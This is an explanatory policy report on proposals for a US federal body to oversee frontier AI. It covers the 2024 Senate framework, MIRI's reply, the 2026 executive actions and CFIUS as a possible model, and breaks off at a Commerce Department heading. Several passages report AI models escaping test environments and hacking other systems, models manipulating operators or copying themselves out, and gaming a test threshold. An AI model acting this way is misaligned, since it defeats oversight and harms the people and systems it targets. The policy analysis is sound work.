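# A US federal body for AI safety oversight and how it could support international agreements on extreme AI risk

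## The problem and the 2024 Senate proposal that framed it

A small number of companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI systems. As of December 2026, no federal statute specifies what precautions they must take against a catastrophe. Members of Congress have tried several times to create an oversight body, meaning a federal committee, office or agency that would apply safety requirements to these companies. Such a body would also matter outside the United States, because a government that cannot see what its own developers are doing can offer other governments little assurance about them. In April 2024, four senators published what they called the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with the extreme risks of advanced AI, and the bills of 2026 still use much of its vocabulary.

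### What counts as extreme risk

Extreme AI risk is the chance that advanced AI helps cause mass-casualty or comparable harm. This can happen through misuse, when someone uses a model to help make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or mount a cyberattack. It can also happen through loss of control, when a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects several schemes for classifying AI risks, including one built on misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and another on malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. It describes such sorting as "fairly subjective", but most of the schemes include misuse and some form of misbehaving AI.

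Legislators need a more precise test than a category of risk, usually a number of victims or a sum of money. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute by giving weapons help that nobody could get from public sources, by committing a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A House bill for an AI "kill switch", which the Office of Rep. Lieu has publicized, sets a much lower threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

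The definitions also differ on the words "single incident", which appear in state laws on frontier AI but not in a federal draft from June 2026, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. A model that helped with thirty small attacks on thirty different days might therefore count as a catastrophic risk under the federal draft but not under the state laws.

### Frontier models and the compute threshold

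Frontier models are among the most capable AI models of their time, such as the general-purpose systems behind the leading chatbots and software agents. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) contrasts them with automated decision systems, which are relatively simple tools that predict one kind of outcome from historical data. These simpler tools can also do harm, but they are not expected to help someone design a pathogen.

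"Most capable" is hard to write into law because nobody knows what a model can do until its developer has trained it. Lawmakers have therefore used the amount of computation that goes into training as a stand-in, since a developer can estimate it beforehand. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, commonly 10^26 operations. A Senate bill of December 2024 would have required owners to report data centers that can perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a data center of that size would reach the threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at their theoretical maximum.

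### Why a government would watch a few companies

A catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product, so developers have too little commercial reason to guard against one. Competition makes this worse. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the developers would all be better off slowing down together, but any one that stopped alone could lose ground to its rivals. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to set up a coordinated framework for slowing risky jumps in capability. This is some evidence that developers do face this dilemma, although large companies can also gain from rules that smaller rivals find harder to meet.

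Outsiders also lack information. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what the models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments (ARI, 2026). The coalition granted that voluntary disclosure had improved, but wrote that companies decide how much to disclose. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said, "No industry gets to police itself," and pointed to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

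The small number of developers makes oversight more practical than it would be for most industries. In a statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin of Florida defended the FRONTIER Act as covering only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. The July text reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

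### Statutes, orders, rules and the bodies behind them

A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. It can create and fund an office, impose duties on private companies, and set penalties for companies that ignore those duties. It stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote, so a president can issue one quickly and a successor can revoke it just as easily. It can draw only on powers that the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the president. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to inform the Department of Commerce about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology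 (NIST), the department's standards agency, to write guidance on evaluating biological and cyber harms. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Agency rules, or regulations, fill in the details of a statute. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final text. The final rules bind companies much as a statute does, but only within the authority Congress gave the agency. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes a "narrow" authority of this kind in a summary of the July FRONTIER text. Under that text, a new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including one on the minimum contents of a developer's safety plan.

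The federal office that tests AI models has no statute of its own, so it depends on whichever administration is in power. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that a June 2026 draft bill would formally authorize the office and give it $100 million a year.

The kind of body matters as much as the kind of law, because an executive department can change policy quickly when the White House wants it to, while an independent commission tends to keep its policies through an election. A department, such as Commerce or Energy, has a single secretary, whom the president appoints with Senate confirmation and can dismiss at will. A commission, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has several members. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an AI regulator on this pattern, lists the usual features: staggered terms, nomination by the president, confirmation by the Senate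 and a near-even split between the parties. Congress has traditionally also barred the president from firing commissioners without cause, but courts have narrowed that protection in recent years.

### The April 2024 framework

Senators Mitt Romney (R), Jack Reed (D), Jerry Moran (R) and Angus King (I) announced their framework on April 16, 2024, in a two-page outline and a letter to the senators then leading the Senate's work on AI. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Sen. Angus King, 2024) reproduces the letter, which asked Congress to consider a "permanent framework". Executive Order 14110 was less than six months old at the time.

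Most of the letter's evidence concerned future risks. It cited many departments and officials who thought advanced AI could one day help make weapons, along with testimony to a Senate subcommittee that the government might lack the authority to respond. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory had told another committee that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. The senators conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the relevant information online, but they worried that a single tool could gather it and give it to non-experts in response to simple prompts.

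AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the policy archive's copy of the outline, covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and it was either broadly capable and general-purpose, or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. A specialized biology model trained with less computation was therefore not covered, however dangerous its purpose. Executive Order 14110 had addressed that case with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data, but the senators did not include it. The Office of Sen. Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* described the covered models as "still yet to be developed", so the proposal would not have applied to any product then on the market.

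Duties attached at three stages, and they grew heavier as a model came closer to the public.

At the hardware stage, companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would report big purchases or heavy use to the oversight entity. They would also have to identify and vet their customers, especially foreign ones. This would give the government a source of information that did not depend on developers coming forward.

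During development, a company would notify the oversight entity before starting a training run. It would build in safeguards against the framework's four risks (biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear) and follow cybersecurity standards to prevent the model from being leaked or stolen. The entity could require reports on these steps but could not block the training run.

The framework's strongest controls applied to deployment. Before releasing a model, a developer would undergo an evaluation and obtain a license. The evaluation would consider only whether the safeguards against the four risks were sufficient. Licenses would be tiered, so a low-risk model might qualify for open-source release, which lets anyone download and run it, while a riskier one might be restricted to vetted customers or limited public use. The tiers would let a regulator allow a restricted release instead of having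 to either approve or refuse a full one, which is useful because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

For the oversight entity itself the senators listed four options and did not choose among them:

- A new interagency coordinating body could take its form from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments jointly review foreign investments for national security risk.
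- The Department of Commerce could do the work through NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, its export control arm.
- The Department of Energy could take it on, given its high-performance computing, its national laboratories and its long practice with classified information.
- Congress could create a new agency, on the ground that frontier models do not fit neatly within any existing one.

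Whichever option Congress chose, the staff would combine AI scientists and engineers with specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, some of them on loan from other agencies. The outline included no penalties, budget or deadlines. The senators presented it as the start of a discussion and asked for comments by May 17.

### MIRI's reply

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked since 2000 on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, sent a reply on the last day. MIRI (2024) called the framework "an excellent first step" but objected to its scope, because all four of the senators' risks begin with a person who wants to do harm. MIRI wanted the framework to also cover "model autonomy," meaning harm that starts with the model's own behavior even when its user is careful and well-intentioned. Its examples were models that launch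 cyberattacks to gain resources, copy themselves out of their developers' systems, or manipulate the people operating them.

Testing a model before release is early enough if the danger is what people do with it, but a model that misbehaves by itself can do so during training or internal use, before the company needs a license. MIRI therefore asked for evaluations during development as well as before deployment. It also wanted security standards to prevent models from escaping as well as from being stolen, and external audits, because AI labs should not be "grading their own homework".

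MIRI admitted that nobody knew how to run such a test well. An autonomy evaluation has to establish everything a model could do, not just what a person can get it to do, and there was no scientific method for showing that testers had found it all. MIRI saw this as a reason to start the research early, though it could also be a reason to keep the requirement out of law until better methods exist. In 2024 MIRI had little evidence of misbehavior, mainly Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening users the year before. The escapes from test environments that Jacobs cited in 2026 are much stronger evidence.

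MIRI also expected the 10^26 threshold to become outdated. It estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of capability about every eight months, so after *t* months a model as capable as one at the original threshold needs only 10^26 × 2^(−*t*/8) operations. Between April 2024 and December 2026, four halvings would reduce the figure to roughly 6 × 10^24. MIRI therefore wanted a regulator that could adjust the threshold quickly, and expected it to go down. The July 2026 FRONTIER text instead allowed the official in charge to raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it.

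The disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. If it marks a fixed level of danger, it should fall as training becomes more efficient, but if it is meant to identify the few leading developers at any given time, it should rise as ordinary companies become able to afford what only the leaders could before.

### From the framework to a bill, and the question of other countries

In December 2024 the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, turned the framework into the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). They chose the Commerce Department to house a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, and replaced the license with something closer to a veto. A developer would test its model and notify the office, which could then take up to 90 days to review the model and could prohibit its release. The bill did not include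 MIRI's main request, and it barred the office from requiring evaluations for anything other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious successors to the 2024 Senate proposal, all of which would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models. Bills before Congress now mention loss of control. For example, the July FRONTIER text lists it as a "critical safety incident", and the kill switch bill makes it a possible trigger for a shutdown.

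The senators also wrote, in one sentence of their April 2024 letter, that the framework should serve as "the basis for international coordination" on extreme risks. MIRI highlighted this point and called such coordination essential. Yet neither the two-page outline nor the December bill had any provision for dealing with other governments. Both mention foreigners mainly as customers to vet and adversaries to stay ahead of.

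That omission looks more serious now. The dilemma Axios describes among companies also exists among countries, since the United States risks falling behind if it slows down and China does not. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

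Anyone designing an oversight body today therefore has to answer two separate questions. The first is whether the body would work at home, which depends on where it sits in government, what it can demand of developers, and whether it has the staff and independence to use its powers. The second is whether the United States could use it to make commitments to other countries, keep them, and check that those countries are keeping theirs.

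## How the US government oversees frontier AI without a statute

Without an oversight body, the executive branch has built its own system from executive orders, export controls and agreements with companies. Most of it dates from after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model much better at hacking than earlier systems. Within three months of the announcement, the administration was influencing when particular models were released to the public, although it had promised to keep government out of the AI industry's way.

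### The offices involved

The main civilian testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Newer federal documents may spell out its name differently because an executive order of September 29, 2026 directed agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump Forms ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate Federal Efforts* (Edwards, 2026).

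CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes its methods can stop cooperating. The Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Many other offices have a role in overseeing frontier AI. The table draws on *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal jobs.

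| Office | Where it sits | Its work on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Commerce Department (NIST) | Tests models for cyber and biological capabilities, including foreign models such as DeepSeek V4 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Commerce Department | Runs export controls, mostly on chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Department of War | Decides which models fall under the June executive order; its AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations and helps willing companies protect their models |
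| Treasury Department | Cabinet department | Co-leads the design of the government's cyber tests for AI and runs a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Co-leads the same tests and helps agencies and infrastructure operators obtain defensive tools |
| Energy Department and its national laboratories | Cabinet department; independent operators run the laboratories | Provide supercomputers, classified facilities and weapons expertise |
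| Office of the National Cyber Director | White House | Reportedly led the drafting of the June order |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | White House | Advises on the cyber tests and on computing power for national security agencies |
| State Department | Cabinet department | Helps write a strategy for working with allies on foreign AI threats |

The president assigned these roles mainly through the June order and a companion memorandum on national security, NSPM-11. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes the memorandum as instructing the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The Energy Department has no task under the order but several under the memorandum, including an AI "test range" for national security uses.

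The division of labor between CAISI and the NSA is unsettled. The NSA has far more cyber specialists than most agencies, but it is an intelligence agency and works largely in secret. OpenAI and others in the industry wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it had reviewed, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI's reports had been one of the few ways outsiders could learn what the government was finding.

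### The executive order of June 2

Executive Order 14409 is mostly about defending computer networks. Its third section, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark tests a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model".

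The framework is the procedure for developers. Under the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give officials access to the model for up to 30 days;
- work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

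The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer than a month. An earlier draft of the order, from May, had allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order expressly does not authorize licensing of the kind the senators proposed in 2024. The president had little choice, since the order cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws, and an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, concluded that courts would immediately block a permit system not based on a particular statute. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA's decision cannot appeal under the order and can only stay out of the program.

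The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model could fall below the threshold and still be very helpful to someone designing a pathogen, or prone to evading its developer's control. CAISI can test for biological capabilities under its own agreements, but the order gives it no decision to make. NIST is only one of the bodies that the lead agencies consult.

### The export controls of June 12

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could act without anyone's consent by applying export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier, and it withdrew both models until July 1.

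Export controls restrict what people in the United States may send or disclose to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, probably because it is hard to identify foreign users of an online service, and because US rules can treat disclosure to a foreign national inside the country as an export.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, says the directive was based on concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and on a dispute over a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The quoted phrase matches wording in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. If the department relied on that act, the directive was backed by civil and criminal penalties, unlike the June order. The act also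 exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A company can apply for a license, appeal within the department or bring a constitutional claim, but its product may be off the market in the meantime.

Export controls are a poor substitute for safety law because they regulate who receives a technology. They give the government no general power to require tests during training or better safeguards on a model that a developer uses only inside its own American offices.

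The public learned of the action because the models disappeared, and had no published standard for judging it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, so the complaint was mainly about how officials had used the power. Officials were also in a legal fight with Anthropic over the Department of War's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk", and without stated criteria, outsiders cannot tell a security judgment from a reprisal. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a sharply critical article from a liberal think tank, conceded that the controls "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same.

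### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Next, two White House offices, those of the national cyber director and the science adviser, asked OpenAI to start by giving its GPT-5.6 models only to a few partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

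OpenAI complied on June 26. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), it said publicly that it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release. The administration gave its approval on July 8, and GPT-5.6 became public the next day, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update* (2026). The voluntary framework was not yet final.

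The request had no legal force, and OpenAI could have refused it. But OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose two products two weeks earlier, and that precedent could matter without a threat from the administration. GPT-5.6 was not a case of licensing in the legal sense, since OpenAI would have broken no rule by releasing the model on June 26, though the difference may have been small from the company's point of view.

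The public learned more about this episode than about the Anthropic action because OpenAI announced the restriction and gave the reason. Still, the public did not learn what officials had tested or why they lifted the limit.

### A framework that nobody may read

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, The Next Web reported. The next day, officials went through it with selected companies, and it became known that they would not publish it.

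Outsiders know about the framework only from leaks. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models (those that developers do not let others download) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30 days, the government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and log everyone who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review, so no single office is answerable for the outcome. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, but it gives the government little warning about what a model might do during training or internal use, a gap MIRI pointed out in 2024.

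The exclusion of open models leaves another gap. Chinese developers offer some of the strongest open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source saying that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Chinese companies have no such motive. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending the framework to cover open models.

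Allied governments also do not know how the framework treats them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner; the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. Two months later, the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question could matter a great deal to a country that runs its own tests, because if a developer has promised the US government exclusive early access, a foreign testing institute may have to wait for the public release.

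Some people have tried to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) shows that on August 7 the group asked the Commerce Department for the complete framework. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

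The autumn arrangements rely on promises by companies. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the parent of xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Edwards lists four commitments: internal controls to monitor models, an internal team to verify the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the correction of any problems.

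On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Department of War's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force answers to the president and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

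The Force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, and part of its purpose is to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). According to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), the 120 days began when the Force adopted its charter on October 15, so the report would be due in mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The study therefore comes much closer to covering the full range of extreme risks than the June order does. The council has an interest in the findings, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a member and Nvidia signed the Accord.

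The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the Force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the dates that the White House then published:

| Date | What each company committed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
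| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

The White House said the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This responds directly to the kind of break-in that models committed during tests earlier in the year. It is also the clearest sign that the administration now treats misbehavior by the models themselves as a problem.

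The commitments are easy to meet formally. A company could be on time by hiring an auditor on December 31, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Each company sets its own "minimum internal standards," so six firms could adopt six different minimums. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that called the Accord "nonbinding" but said the meeting "adds heft" to it. That seems fair. Journalists can now check whether a particular company took a specific step by a set date, which they could not do in September. But a company that objects to a commitment can abandon it and face only embarrassment and the government's displeasure.

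### The case for speed and flexibility

The administration's best argument is that it has acted while Congress has not. The senators' April 2024 framework took eight months to become a bill, which then died. The June order led to a completed framework in 60 days. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have given an official three times as long just to write each set of rules.

Officials can also change classified thresholds as models improve, the kind of quick adjustment that MIRI had wanted. The administration was concerned with hacking at the start of the summer, but by the end of the year it was asking companies to monitor their models' alignment, without needing an amendment. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet, presents the order as a way to protect infrastructure while keeping the American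 lead. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the benefit as an "early look" at powerful models. The 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 was a small drawback if the tests found anything worth fixing.

Officials have defended the secrecy on national security grounds and because the framework is still changing. A published benchmark could show an adversary what the government fears most, and could let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold.

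### The case against discretion and secrecy

Critics with very different politics have reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June program a de facto system of involuntary preapproval. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that an unpublished testing regime violates the rule of law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

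Critics' practical complaint is that companies cannot plan. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Secrecy may even weaken the program, because firms that have not seen the framework may decide not to join, a worry Semafor found in the industry.

The political complaint is about favoritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, or who delays one company's release while a competitor that the president's family has invested in goes ahead. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but the present arrangement has no reliable way to detect such cases. The think tank wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override.

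Keeping the tests secret is much easier to defend than keeping the procedure secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another critic from the right, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but told The Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a workable compromise that the government would lose little by adopting. The tests would stay classified, but developers could tell from a public measure of computing power or capability whether to expect a review.

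Making these arrangements permanent is harder. The next president could revoke the June order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's, and could let the Accord and the Force lapse.

### What the Force can coordinate

The departments answer to the president, so with White House backing the Force could settle whether CAISI or the NSA leads on testing, make agencies share results, and stop two offices from giving a developer contradictory requests. Its leaders can also help through their own offices. Clayton oversees intelligence on foreign AI, Michael's department is a major customer for the technology, and Kupor can speed up the hiring of specialists. Ferguson's FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might sue a signatory that falsely advertised its compliance with the Accord.

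None of the Force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses both CAISI and the export control bureau, or from the State Department, which would normally deal with allies. The Force could still coordinate with those departments, but that depends on attention from the White House, where Horizon observed that power is "somewhat informal and can shift quickly".

The Force has influence over companies but very little authority. If a developer trained a model with dangerous capabilities, declined to join the framework and used the model only for its own research, the Force could not order it to report the training run, admit an auditor or stop. Biden's 2023 order based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial preparedness, but the June order has no equivalent. The Force also cannot fine anyone or spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

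The same limits would apply if another government asked for evidence that American developers were behaving safely. The Force could report that the six companies had hired their auditors, but it could pass on the auditors' findings only if the companies chose to share them.

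## Where to place the body: committee, existing department or new agency

Only a statute can create the power over developers that the Super Intelligence Force lacks, and it must specify which body will hold that power. That choice determines which officials see a developer's secrets and which office a foreign government would contact about an American model. The main candidates are still the four named in the senators' 2024 outline: an interagency committee, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency. Members of Congress have since written bills for each of these except the committee, which could follow the existing example of CFIUS.

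### A committee on the CFIUS pattern

CFIUS reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, along with some smaller investments and land deals, for risks to national security. By its own account it dates from 1975, and at first it ran on presidential authority alone, as the Super Intelligence Force does now. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2025) describes how Congress then gave it a legal basis in stages. In 1988, when members worried about Japanese firms buying defense suppliers, Congress wrote the review process into the Defense Production Act. In 2007, after a firm from the United Arab Emirates tried to buy the commercial operations of six American ports, Congress put the committee itself into statute, and in 2018 it widened the committee's jurisdiction. The Force could follow the same path, though the first CFIUS statute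 came 13 years after the committee was created.

The secretary of the Treasury chairs the committee. The other members are the heads of the Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, the US Trade Representative and the director of the White House science office. The director of national intelligence has no vote but supplies a threat analysis. Treasury's staff receive every filing, and Treasury leads each review jointly with one other agency.

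Most filings are voluntary. Companies file anyway because clearance brings a "safe harbor", which largely prevents the government from reopening the deal, whereas a deal that nobody reported stays open to review indefinitely. A short filing, called a declaration, gets an answer within 30 days. CFIUS gives these limits for a full notice:

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Review | 45 days |
| Investigation, if needed | 45 days |
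| Extension in extraordinary circumstances | 15 days |
| Decision by the president, if the committee refers the case | 15 days |

A case should therefore take at most 120 days. In practice it can take longer, because the parties can withdraw a notice with the committee's permission and refile it, which restarts the clock. In 2023 parties withdrew 57 of 233 notices during the investigation, and most refiled.

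A CFIUS review rarely ends in a prohibition. When the committee finds a risk that no other law can adequately address, it can negotiate or impose conditions on the deal, and a lead agency then monitors compliance. The committee adopted such conditions for 43 notices in 2023, or 18% of the total. The parties abandoned another 14 deals because the committee could not resolve its concerns or because they rejected its terms.

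Only the president can prohibit a deal. He must first find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might impair national security, and conclude that other laws are inadequate to protect it. Presidents had used this power nine times by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. One of those cases shows that the outcome can depend on who is president. Joe Biden blocked the purchase of U.S. Steel by Japan's Nippon Steel, but Donald Trump ordered a new review in April 2025 and announced a month later that the deal could go ahead as a "partnership".

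The statute bars courts from reviewing the president's decision, but companies can still challenge the process behind it on constitutional grounds, as Crowell & Moring's *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014) explains. In September 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, a Delaware corporation with two Chinese owners, to give up four wind farm projects it had acquired in Oregon. Ralls sued, and in July 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the government had deprived the company of property without due process, the first such ruling by an appeals court, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2014). Under the ruling, the government has to notify the company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, according to *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014).

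The ruling is narrow, however. Morgan Lewis pointed out that a company has no right to see or rebut classified evidence and cannot contest the president's finding that a threat exists. If the decisive evidence against a model came from a classified benchmark, like the one under the June order, a developer could have all the procedural rights that Ralls won and still not learn why its model was blocked. Its property claim might also be weaker, since it would still own the model it could not release, whereas Ralls had to give up something it owned. Congress could go beyond the constitutional minimum by letting company employees with security clearances see the test results.

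Several parts of CFIUS would transfer well to AI. Joint leadership would let the Energy Department handle nuclear questions and Homeland Security handle questions about power grids, with one office as the developer's point of contact. Its mitigation agreements resemble the restricted licenses of the 2024 framework, and a lead agency could check that a developer was limiting a model to vetted customers. CFIUS handled 342 filings in 2023, so reviewing the major releases of a handful of AI developers should be manageable. The law also exempts filings from the Freedom of Information Act, which makes companies more willing to hand over trade secrets. But CFIUS will not confirm that it has a case, so copying its confidentiality rules would preserve much of the secrecy that critics dislike in the present arrangements.

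The main difficulty is that CFIUS reviews transactions, which happen once. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, then update it and connect it to new tools, while users find ways around its safeguards that testers missed. A safe harbor would be a serious mistake because the government would give up its right to reopen the case just as the most useful evidence began to arrive. Congress could limit clearance to one version of a model or leave out the safe harbor. The committee would then need staff to monitor models all year, and it would start to resemble an agency run by nine officials.

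The committee would also need a laboratory. CFIUS mostly has to judge who a buyer is and what access the deal would give it, and intelligence agencies already collect information on both. Finding out what a new model can do requires experiments, and a committee of department heads would have to borrow testers from another organization to run them.

A committee does have an advantage in diplomacy, because the State Department has a seat on it. Congress told CFIUS in 2018 to coordinate with allies, and some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from part of its rules. An AI committee could similarly shorten its review of a model that a trusted foreign institute had already tested.

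### The Commerce Department

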